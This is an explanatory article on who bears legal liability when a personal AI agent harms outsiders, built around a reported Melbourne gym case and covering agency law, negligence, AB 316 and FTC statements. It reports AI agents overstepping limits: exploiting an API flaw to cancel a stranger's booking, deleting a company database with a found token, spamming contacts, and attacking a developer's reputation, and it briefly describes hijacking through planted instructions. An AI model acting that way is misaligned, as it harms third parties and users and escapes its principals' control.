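# Who is liable when a personal AI agent harms someone other than its user

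## What a personal AI agent is, and whom it can harm

A personal AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks for one person, its user. It may read that person's mail, write to other people, book and cancel things, and change records on somebody else's computers. These actions can affect people who never agreed to deal with an AI system. When one of them suffers a loss, liability law determines who bears it: the user, one of the companies or volunteers who supplied the agent, or the injured person.

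### The Melbourne gym case

In August 2026 the broadcaster ABC News reported an incident over a place in a gym class that other outlets later called Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack. Andrew Bird, who works in Melbourne for a company that sells AI products, was tired of competing for classes that fill up fast. He gave the task to OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model operate a computer and online accounts. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates*, dates the events to April and adds that Bird chatted with the agent over WhatsApp and had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

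TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) gives the clearest timeline of the events, and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports how they ended.

| What Bird asked | What the agent did |
| --- | --- |
| Book a place in a gym class | Found a way to book months ahead of the normal booking window |
| Whether it could move him up the waitlist for another class, where he stood fourth | Cancelled the reservation of the member in first place, which moved Bird to third, and told him so |
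| Undo the cancellation | Replied that it could not put the member back |
| Write up the flaw and report it | Wrote an email about the flaw and sent it to the booking-software provider |

The accounts differ on two details that would matter to a lawyer. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent only offered Bird the early bookings, while Tidy and Information Age report that it made them. TechRepublic reports that Bird asked whether the agent could move him up the waitlist, but according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, he asked it to do so. This difference matters because only an instruction calls for action. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, took a middle position the day after the story broke. ASD (2026) says the agent achieved the task Bird had requested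 by a means he had not explicitly approved.

A booking site has a page that members see and, behind it, an API, the interface through which programs send commands to the server. Before cancelling a reservation, the server should check that it belongs to the person cancelling it. This server did not check, and as far as the reports show, nobody stole or guessed a password. TechRepublic notes that the security organisation OWASP put this type of flaw first in its 2023 list of API risks. Bird writes in his own account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, that other commands on the same system did enforce the check. That would explain why the agent could remove a stranger from the list but could not rejoin it in the stranger's name.

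Nearly all of the story comes from Bird and his chat log. His post, which Tidy reports he later deleted, says the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations but does not say that it did. The evidence for the cancellation comes from messages ABC News quoted, including "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". Information Age reported considerable public scepticism, since Bird's employer sells AI. The displaced member had not spoken publicly by 12 August, and Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, knew of no formal complaint.

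A later experiment makes the story easier to believe. The security firm Aikido built a mock gym site with the same two flaws and ran an April build of OpenClaw on Opus 4.6 against it ten times. TechRepublic reports that the agent bypassed the booking window in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another fictitious user's reservation, though no researcher had told it to exploit anything. The test was small, with ten runs on one mock site, and Aikido had turned off the model's extended reasoning, which the firm thought made refusals less likely. Still, the results suggest that this combination of model and software would sometimes cancel another user's reservation.

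### The parts of an agent and the people behind them

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and let twenty researchers try to break them. Their description of the set-up is a good guide to an agent's components.

The **model** is a large language model, which produces text, including commands that it can't carry out on its own. The **surrounding software** carries out the commands, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. In OpenClaw, this software is a gateway that connects the user's chosen model to chat channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. The scheduler can activate the agent every 30 minutes without a message from the user, although in the experiment humans still initiated most of the agents' actions.

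**Memory** in OpenClaw is a set of text files containing operating instructions, a profile of the user, long-term notes and daily logs. The agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. After some months, it may therefore behave differently from the agent its user installed, even if no supplier has released an update. **Tools** are the programs the agent can run, such as a browser, a mail client or the computer's command line.

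**Account access** determines what the tools can reach. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default access every local file, password and service. On a rented remote machine, the user can grant access one service at a time. Users have a strong incentive to grant a lot of access, because OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, as Krebs on Security (2026) observed.

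In the gym case, the model composed the cancellation, OpenClaw sent it, Bird's access let it reach the server, and the server executed it. Each step involved a different person or organisation.

Bird is the user. The agent-software maker is Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, together with the project's volunteers. Fortune (2026) describes the program as free and open-source. CGTN (2026) reported that Steinberger has since announced a move to OpenAI and that OpenClaw will continue under a foundation, so naming the organisation behind the software takes some care. Steinberger told Bloomberg News, "It's simply not done yet" (The Star, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, 2026). He told Information Age that any such software could have produced the same result at the gym, and that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually refuse.

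Anthropic is the model developer. According to TechRepublic, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it published a warning that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without seeking permission. The host is whoever operates the machine the agent runs on, which may be a cloud company or the user at home. Bird has not said which it was in his case. Some agents have further suppliers. For example, OpenClaw users can install "skills", which are add-on programs that other users write.

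The agent harmed the member who lost the place, the gym, and the maker of the booking software the gym relied on. The gym and the software maker are in an awkward position because the agent misused their system, but the missing check in the software's API also let the agent harm the member.

The last role, and the easiest to overlook, is the deployer, who assembles an agent from a model, software and tools and puts it into service. When a company sells a finished assistant, the company is the deployer and the customer is only a user. With open-source software, there may be no such company. The user is then also the deployer, because they pick the model, install the program, connect the accounts, set the permissions and write the instructions.

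*Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, accordingly lists Anthropic and Steinberger as developers, Bird as deployer and the removed gym member as harmed. The deployer label has no legal force, and statutes define the term in their own ways. The EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional activity. Still, someone who configures an agent makes choices that a customer of a finished product does not, and those choices may count for or against them.

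### Third parties and the ways agents harm them

A third party is a person affected by the agent who is neither its user nor one of its suppliers. The displaced gym member is a clear example, a stranger who had no dealings with Bird and no way of knowing that an agent was involved. Other third parties have some connection to the user. A counterparty is someone the agent deals with on the user's behalf, such as a seller, a landlord or, here, the gym. A contact is someone whose details or messages the agent can reach through the user's accounts. A friend who once emailed the user about a medical worry is a contact, and probably does not know that software now reads the mailbox.

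Agents harm these people in four main ways.

- **Leaks.** The agent passes on information about someone, usually a contact, to a person who should not have it. Disclosure of sensitive information was among the failures that Shapira and colleagues documented, as was compliance with requests from people who did not own the agent.
- **False statements.** The agent misleads a counterparty, or publishes something untrue and damaging about a person. In February 2026 an agent published a post that accused the software developer Scott Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Simon Willison quoted Shambaugh's own description of it on his weblog: an attempt to bully its way into his software by attacking his reputation. Whether a post like that is false in the legal sense, or just rude, is a separate matter.
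- **Overreach.** The agent pursues the user's task by an act the user did not ask for. The gym case belongs here. So does the experience of Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts too, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).
- **Hijacking.** An outsider takes over what the agent does, often by planting instructions in text that it reads. A hidden line on a web page might induce an agent to reveal personal data, as Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains.

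The categories overlap because leaks and false statements are kinds of injury, while overreach and hijacking are causes of injury. A hijacked agent that forwards a contact's letters, for example, has also produced a leak. The cause matters to liability because it changes who else is to blame. A hijacking involves a human wrongdoer, though often one nobody can find, while in a case of overreach there may be no one who wanted the harmful act. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes this pattern, in which humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means.

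### The legal words

Only a legal person can be liable, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and answer claims in court. "Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News. The agent therefore cannot be a defendant, and its apology to Bird ("I should have been more careful with the test") has no legal standing. Anyone who wants compensation needs a claim against a person or organisation behind the agent.

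**Contract** law enforces promises between the people who made them. Bird has a contract with his gym, and the displaced member presumably does too, but the displaced member has no contract with Bird, Steinberger or Anthropic. Many legal systems let an outsider enforce a contract that two other people made for the outsider's benefit, but nobody writes software terms to benefit strangers on a waitlist. Those terms more often limit what the supplier owes its own customer.

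**Tort** law covers wrongs that don't depend on a prior agreement between the parties. A pedestrian, for example, can claim against a careless driver they have never met. The usual remedy is damages, which is money meant to make good the loss. Each tort, such as negligence, defamation or trespass, has its own list of things the claimant must prove. Statutes add further rights to sue, for example over misuse of personal data or intrusion into computers. A third party with no contract must usually find a tort or statute that fits the particular harm. A leaked letter and a cancelled booking may call for different claims, even if the same agent caused both.

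In **regulation**, public authorities make rules and can enforce them with orders and fines. Fines go to the state, and the injured person gets nothing from them unless the statute also creates a right to compensation. Official advice is weaker still. In response to the gym case, ASD recommended that people limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a human approve the agents' actions, particularly where those actions might affect other users, but ignoring that advice carries no penalty of its own.

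In tort, much depends on **fault**, meaning that the defendant either intended the harm or failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is liability for carelessness towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Under a fault rule, the displaced member would have to identify something a particular person did wrong, such as the access Bird gave or a supplier's failure to include safeguards.

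Under **strict liability**, the defendant must pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. Many countries apply this rule to makers of defective products. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which can be hard when a model, a program, a memory file and a faulty API all contributed.

The last term is **pure economic loss**, financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. If a van blocks a street and customers stay away from a shop, the shopkeeper's lost takings are pure economic loss. Wages the shopkeeper lost in hospital after being hit by the van would not be, because they follow from an injury. English and American courts are often unwilling to compensate pure economic loss in negligence, partly out of fear that one careless act would expose the defendant to claims from an unlimited number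 of people. Personal agents act on bookings, payments, records and messages, so they seldom cause physical injury, and the harm they do will very often be pure economic loss or not financial at all. The gym member lost a place in a queue, which may have cost them no money. A seller who ships goods on credit because an agent misstated the user's income loses money without suffering any injury or property damage.

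## Principal and agent: when the user answers for what the AI does

When an AI agent harms someone else, the user is the obvious person to sue, because the agent was doing the user's work. The common law has long had rules, known as agency law, for people who act through other people. Because these rules share the word "agent" with AI, people are inclined to apply them to AI unchanged. This works much less well in tort cases than in contract cases, where it gives roughly the right answers even though the law reaches them through different rules.

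### What makes someone a legal agent

American agency law comes mostly from state court decisions. The standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. It doesn't bind courts, but they rely on it heavily. The Restatement's definition, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), requires two people to agree that one, the legal agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The legal agent then gains the power to change the principal's legal relations, according to the Restatement's introduction, quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026). For example, when an assistant orders chairs for an employer, the employer owes the price.

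That power depends on authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the legal agent to do, plus whatever the legal agent reasonably understands the task to require. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do that, since the boss stressed the urgency and set no budget. By the same reasoning, a user who tells a personal agent to book a train to a wedding has accepted an ordinary fare and a seat reservation, but not a private sleeper cabin.

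The counterparty usually can't see the principal's instructions, so the law also recognises apparent authority. This exists when something the principal said or did leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that the legal agent has authority. Suppose a user emails a landlord, "My assistant is handling this, please settle the terms with it", after privately telling the personal agent not to agree to a deposit above $1,000. The agent agrees to $1,500. Under the rules for human agents, the landlord could hold the user to that figure. The landlord could not do so if the only sign of authority were the agent's own claim to have it.

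A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If a personal agent buys concert tickets that nobody asked for, and the user learns the price and goes to the concert anyway, the user has in effect approved the purchase. To ratify an act, the principal must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction, including the bad parts. In the gym case, Andrew Bird rejected his agent's act by telling it to undo the cancellation.

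Finally, who is bound by a contract depends partly on what the seller knows about the principal. An email signed "AI assistant to Maria Lopez" discloses her, and the contract is between Lopez and the seller. If the email mentioned only "a client", a human agent would also become a party to the contract, because the seller can't check the credit of an unnamed buyer. If the agent writes from its own address as "Casey Reed" and mentions no one else, the principal is undisclosed, and the seller would be entitled to hold Casey to the deal, but when Casey is software there is no such person to hold. Many personal agents write from the user's own account in the user's name, so the seller knows who the buyer is but not that a program wrote the message.

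### Why a program is not a legal agent

The Restatement, in a comment Kolt quotes, says that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and so can be neither principals nor agents. The main reason is that agency requires consent, and a program never agrees to serve; it runs when somebody starts it.

Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but points to two weak spots. The comment calls programs instrumentalities only "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes, and the Restatement's drafters supported it with a single article, although others had argued the opposite. Some scholars treat agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying it grows with the software's autonomy. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, replies that agency law stops being useful just when autonomy becomes a problem, because a principal doesn't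 answer for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If courts accepted that personal agents were legal agents, users would gain the argument that a deal doesn't bind them because the agent exceeded its authority.

### Contracts made through software

Legislators dealt with automated contracts without settling that debate. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing what it does. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or the resulting terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual.

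Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, and section 9 determines whom it binds. Under section 9, an electronic message is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which can include running a program. The user is therefore bound just as if they had sent an order by fax, and a court does not have to decide whether the AI agent had authority. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it requires that the electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. Whether an action meets that condition can be disputed, especially when an attacker has hijacked the agent and sent the message.

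UETA was written mainly for programs that follow fixed instructions, such as a warehouse system that reorders stock. Its official comments mention that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happens.

### An agent with a $500 limit agrees to pay $700

Suppose a user tells a personal agent to buy a second-hand bicycle for at most $500. The agent haggles with the seller from the user's messaging account and finally writes, "Agreed, $700." The table compares this with a human assistant who makes the same mistake while writing under their own name.

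| What else is true | A human assistant agreed | A personal agent agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user had told the seller to settle the price with the assistant or agent | The user owes $700 and can recover $200 from the assistant | The user owes $700 |
| The seller has seen nothing but the messages | The user owes nothing, but the seller can sue the assistant | The user probably owes $700 |
| The seller knew about the $500 limit | The user owes nothing | The user can probably escape the contract for mistake |
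| The user learns the price and keeps the bicycle | The user owes $700 | The user owes $700 |

In the second row, the seller has no claim against the user because a human assistant has no actual authority above $500. The seller can't claim even $500, since it never agreed to that price. The assistant is liable for claiming authority they lacked. When the user has to pay, the assistant owes the user the amount above $500. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a close parallel, in which an agent with a $100 limit for sending a document spends $150 and must cover the other $50.

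A message sent by software counts as the user's own, and contract law generally goes by what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have understood. The seller never saw the user's $500 limit. Agency law might well reach the same result by analogy, because a user who lets software write from their account has given the seller a reason to trust what it sends. The bigger difference is that the user has no human assistant to recover the $200 from. A claim against the supplier would have to overcome the supplier's terms of service.

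The user's best defense is mistake. American courts can release a party who made a mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know about it. This would help if the agent had revealed that its limit was $500 and the seller had then persuaded it to pay $700, but not much if $700 was a normal price. UETA's rule on errors lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it probably does not cover an error by the user's own agent.

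A contract made by software may be binding even at an extreme price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades in which automated programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether anyone had taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs were deterministic and did only what the programmer had written. When a language model negotiates the price of a bicycle, there is no programmer whose knowledge a court could examine in the same way.

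A more expensive version of the $700 case has already happened. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. No court ruled on the dispute. As in most disputes of this size, the parties bargained, and the legal rules mattered mainly as a threat.

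### The argument for making the user answer for torts

The displaced gym member has no contract to rely on and needs a tort. If the user did nothing careless, the claim would have to rest on vicarious liability, the rule under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong without being at fault. The argument for extending the rule to personal agents has three premises:

1. The user directs the agent and benefits from its work.
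2. Anyone who directs others for their own benefit answers for the torts those others commit in the course of the work.
3. The agent did something that would be a tort if a person had done it.

If all three hold, the user pays. The argument is intuitively appealing. Kolt quotes the scholar Paula Dalley, who sees the same idea as the founding principle of agency law, that someone who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice.

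The benefit in the first premise is usually easy to show. Bird, for example, moved up a place on the waitlist because his agent removed someone else. The user's direction of the agent is more doubtful. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, lists four parties that steer an agent: the organisation that trains the model, the host that sets its system instructions, the developer who adds prompts and tools, and the user. When their instructions conflict, the developer's override the user's for safety and security reasons. A user whose instructions a software company can override has less control than an employer normally has.

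But no employer has perfect control. The Restatement's comments acknowledge that human agents are not automatons, and treat the right to give instructions, assess the work and end the relationship as enough control. Users have all of those rights. Shared control doesn't rule out liability either. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same worker's carelessness because both had the right to supervise him. On that reasoning, a software company's control is a reason to add it as a defendant, but doesn't release the user. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home and writes its instruction files also has far more control than a subscriber to a finished assistant.

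Another reason not to let control alone decide liability comes from Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes. He warns that if less control means less liability, people who run AI programs can escape liability by failing to control them. A user who checks each step would then face more liability than one who lets the agent run overnight.

The second premise overstates the law. Employers answer for their employees' torts, but people who hire independent contractors generally don't. A homeowner isn't usually liable when a roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by. The difference is whether the hirer controls the manner and means of the work. The Restatement treats even an unpaid helper as an employee if the principal has that control. English law also makes a car's owner liable for someone who drives it at the owner's request and for the owner's purposes, a rule the House of Lords confirmed in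 *Morgans v Launchbury* (1972). Vicarious liability can therefore reach a private household, so the objection that it is only about employment isn't decisive. The harder problem is that people tell personal agents what result they want and leave the method to the software, which looks a lot like hiring an independent contractor.

### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao's framework, which is based on this resemblance, sorts the harmful step in an incident by how the human's plan relates to what the AI did.

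In pure tool use, the human controls every step, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. In collaborative planning, which covers most personal agents, the user sets a goal and the agent picks the means. Yao likens this user to the client of an independent contractor. Sometimes the human carries out the AI's advice, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. For those cases Yao turns to professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. The third type is autonomous drift, in which the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a "frolic", the legal term for an employee leaving the job to pursue their own business. Because an employer isn't liable for a frolic, the user wouldn't be liable for drift, but the developer would be liable under strict product liability for a design that made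 it possible.

To tell these apart, a court would read the agent's log to see whether the user set an overall goal and whether a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk, for example because it affected a third party, and was taken without anyone confirming it.

The gym cancellation is collaborative planning under this test. Bird wanted to move up the waitlist, and removing the member in first place was a means to that end, though a bad one. The removal affected a third party, and Bird did not confirm it. Yao would therefore place liability on the developer or deployer who left the agent free to do such things. But Bird also deployed the agent, so he could bear some of the liability in that role that he avoids as a user.

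The comparison with contractors also has a problem that better logs wouldn't fix. When a client isn't liable for a contractor's tort, the victim can still sue the contractor, but the victim can't sue software. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, which may be good policy but doesn't follow from the contractor rule.

The frolic comparison is weaker still, because *Agents Aren't Agents* draws the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. To decide whether an employee acted within the job, courts consider whether the employee was serving a personal purpose. Software has no personal purposes and doesn't get drunk or tired, so the paper treats every deviation, apart from very exceptional cases, as part of the job. The paper is discussing companies that provide agents, but its reasoning applies equally to users. The same cases about employees who stray from their work can therefore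 support full liability or none, which suggests that they don't settle the matter.

### The missing tort

The third premise has the deepest problem. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a tort that another committed. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. So even if an agent does something that would be a tort if a person did it, the agent has committed no tort for which the user could be vicariously liable.

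An employer can be liable for a worker's wrong even when the victim cannot sue the worker, but that rule doesn't help to make a user liable for an AI agent that cannot legally do wrong. In the English case *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman fell through a trapdoor that her husband, who worked for the same employer, had left open. The employer had to pay, even though spouses could not then sue each other in tort. But the husband had breached a duty of care to his wife and was only immune from being sued for it.

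Section 7.04 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for an act they authorised if the legal agent's conduct was a tort, or if the principal would have been liable for doing the same thing personally. (Further rules cover false statements that a legal agent makes with apparent authority.) Treating software as an instrument gives the same result more simply. A user who tells an AI agent to delete a rival's bookings has deleted them, even though the software owed the rival no duty. Neither approach works well for overreach, where the user authorised the goal but not the act.

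Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Kolt cites, would close the gap with objective standards. A court would ascribe intentions to the AI agent based on what it did, without asking whether it has a mind. They argue that it would be unfair to let people lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human. This is a strong argument. If Bird had sent an overeager friend to sort out his booking, the member's rights against Bird would depend on the relationship between the two men. It is hard to see why using software instead of the friend should remove the question altogether.

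*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without making them legal persons or giving them rights. An agent that broke such a duty would have committed a wrong, and a person or company could then be held vicariously liable for it. Legislators would still have to define carelessness and intention for a language model. They would also have to choose which person or company pays the damages, because the agent has no money. Once they had chosen, they could make that person or company directly liable without giving the agent a duty.

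Supporters can fairly reply that the duty would not only support claims for damages but also give developers a legal standard to build towards. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want to prevent "AI henchmen", agents so obedient to their users that they carry out illegal orders. As a way of compensating outsiders, though, the proposal mostly leaves the hard choice to be made elsewhere.

The third premise can also fail for a reason unrelated to AI. If a friend of Bird's had cancelled the booking by hand, the friend might not have committed a tort against the member, who may have lost no money. Tort law gives limited protection against small non-physical harms, whoever causes them, and this accounts for some of the apparent gap in AI law.

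### How far the analogy goes

None of these writers thinks agency law can simply absorb personal agents. They disagree about how much of it is worth borrowing.

Kolt borrows the most from agency law, though as a way of thinking about the problem and not as law that courts should apply directly. Kolt considers the Restatement's rules on authorised torts, and on principals who choose or supervise their agents carelessly, good models for deciding when someone should pay, but less helpful for deciding who. To decide who, Kolt would look at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. This test would place more liability on a model developer with a large safety team than on a hobbyist with a laptop, and it doesn't reward anyone for giving up control.

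Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for the remedies. Software lacks the fear of lawsuits that is part of why human agents behave well. But software that shops online can act only through sellers' interfaces, which can enforce limits more reliably than the threat of damages can. This argument is persuasive for buying and selling, where card companies and retailers already have systems for handling errors. The gym case is a problem for it, because the interface there let one customer's agent cancel another customer's booking.

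*Agents Aren't Agents* is the most sceptical of the three. It argues that even if a future law made AI agents legal persons, they could not give a user the undivided loyalty that agency law demands, because several companies' instructions shape what they do. The roles also change from case to case. Someone who books through an airline's own AI agent is the third party in the transaction, not the principal. When a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book to publishers, the agency is the legal agent, and the paper argues that it should take full responsibility for what the software does. This approach works when there is a company to hold responsible, but is less useful when the user has assembled the agent from free software and a model.

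These writers also have different victims in mind. *Agents Aren't Agents* focuses chiefly on users who trust an assistant too much, and Desai and Riedl focus on buyers and sellers. A stranger on a waitlist doesn't quite fit either group, although Kolt does want agents to respect interests beyond their users' own.

### Blaming the agent: California's AB 316

A defendant, whether a user or a company, could argue that the AI agent's independent decision caused the harm and broke the chain of causation leading back to them. California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system, so it covers a private user as well as Anthropic or Steinberger.

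AB 316 removes a defence but does not give anyone a right to sue. If the gym case arose in California and the displaced member sued Bird, he could not argue that the agent had acted alone. The member would still have to prove every element of a tort, such as negligence, or Bird would win without needing a defence. The statute does not create vicarious liability for software either. Yao likewise concludes that the law rejects autonomy as an excuse without settling how to divide responsibility among users and developers.

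The statute also lets defendants present other arguments and evidence, including on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Bird could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected a booking assistant to remove a stranger, or that the gym's software supplier was to blame for the missing check. The first argument is close to the defence the statute forbids, that the agent acted by itself. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how judges distinguish the two.

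### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, attacked the same excuse at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, who quotes the remark in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls the speech the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he is chairman. Ferguson added that when AI companies had described a system as out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

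That oversimplifies the incidents. Brinsa's counterexample is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. In doing so, it broke its written safety rules. Ferguson's legal point still holds, though, because the agent could delete the database only with access that people had left within its reach.

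The speech has no legal force of its own, and Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports it. Ferguson doesn't want new legislation yet, and in April he told lawmakers that the FTC should use its existing powers and not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Those powers may be enough to worry companies. Zweifel-Keegan writes that by early October news reports had confirmed a formal FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR that covers incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

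Ferguson's position doesn't make developers liable for everything their agents do, either. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, his view then was that a company supplying a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The statute he enforces targets unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, so it would rarely reach a private person who wanted a place in a gym class. It also gives private individuals no right to sue users or companies.

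## Negligence: what care users and companies owe to outsiders

A negligence claim avoids the main problem with vicarious liability, because the injured person doesn't have to show that the software committed a wrong. The claim is about what a person or company did, such as granting an agent too much access or shipping it without a confirmation step. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm. With personal agents, more claims will probably fail on the last requirement than on any other, because outsiders mostly lose money, time or peace of mind, and negligence law often doesn't compensate for those losses.

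Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on harm by AI agents, so the best guides are two official documents from 2026. One is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July and produced by six barristers and a wider group of experts. It covers unintended harm. It doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

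*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records the discussions of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their main example resembles the gym case, which became public three months later. Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent can't reach the file with her details because the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance, so it hacks the company's servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, some of which identity thieves use. Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action, but its written reasoning shows that it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

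### Who owes a duty to strangers

Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of care because careless driving can injure them. The same reasoning applies to an agent that controls something physical. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident sleeps and starts a fire. A guest burned in the fire could easily show that whoever set up the agent owed them a duty of care.

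Courts usually want a closer connection between the parties when nobody is in physical danger. The Singapore group agreed that everyone who supplied or used Alice's agent could foresee that their carelessness might harm the cloud company and its customers. But they doubted that the assistant's maker was close enough to these victims, since a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that a company that controls how an agent works is close enough to its potential victims, because it should have them in mind.

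The user is the easiest defendant to connect to the victim. According to Whittaker, the UK taskforce thought a careless user would probably be liable for foreseeable harm. Andrew Bird had also joined the same waitlist as the member whose place his agent cancelled, so the people at risk were a small group.

The liability of **the deployer**, if it is a company, is harder to predict. The taskforce thought that the developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, would probably be liable for carelessness, but a personal assistant has a much broader purpose. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes the taskforce's suggestion that a developer who has sent out updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty. The taskforce relied on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the English Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers of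 open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to the coins' owners. That could matter to OpenClaw's maintainers, who also patch free software. But a stranger on a waitlist has never heard of OpenClaw, whereas the coins' owners depended on the software they were suing over.

**The model developer** has the best defence. The taskforce thought it unlikely that a developer would owe a duty of care over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model, since people can use such a model for almost anything. This argument is less convincing for agents than for chatbots. The Singapore paper notes that some developers now train models specifically to operate computers. Those developers can hardly call it unforeseeable that customers let the model click buttons on other people's websites.

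### Whether anyone must foresee the exact act

Nobody at Anthropic, and probably not Bird either, pictured an agent removing a stranger from a gym waitlist. But negligence law doesn't generally require a defendant to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy stumbled over a lamp, which fell into the manhole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

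The Singapore group applies the same rule to agents. A defendant owes a duty only if it could foresee some risk of harm, and owes damages only for types of harm it could foresee. How the harm happens usually doesn't matter. In the group's example, a company runs a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company didn't expect theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could lose people money, so the claim can still proceed.

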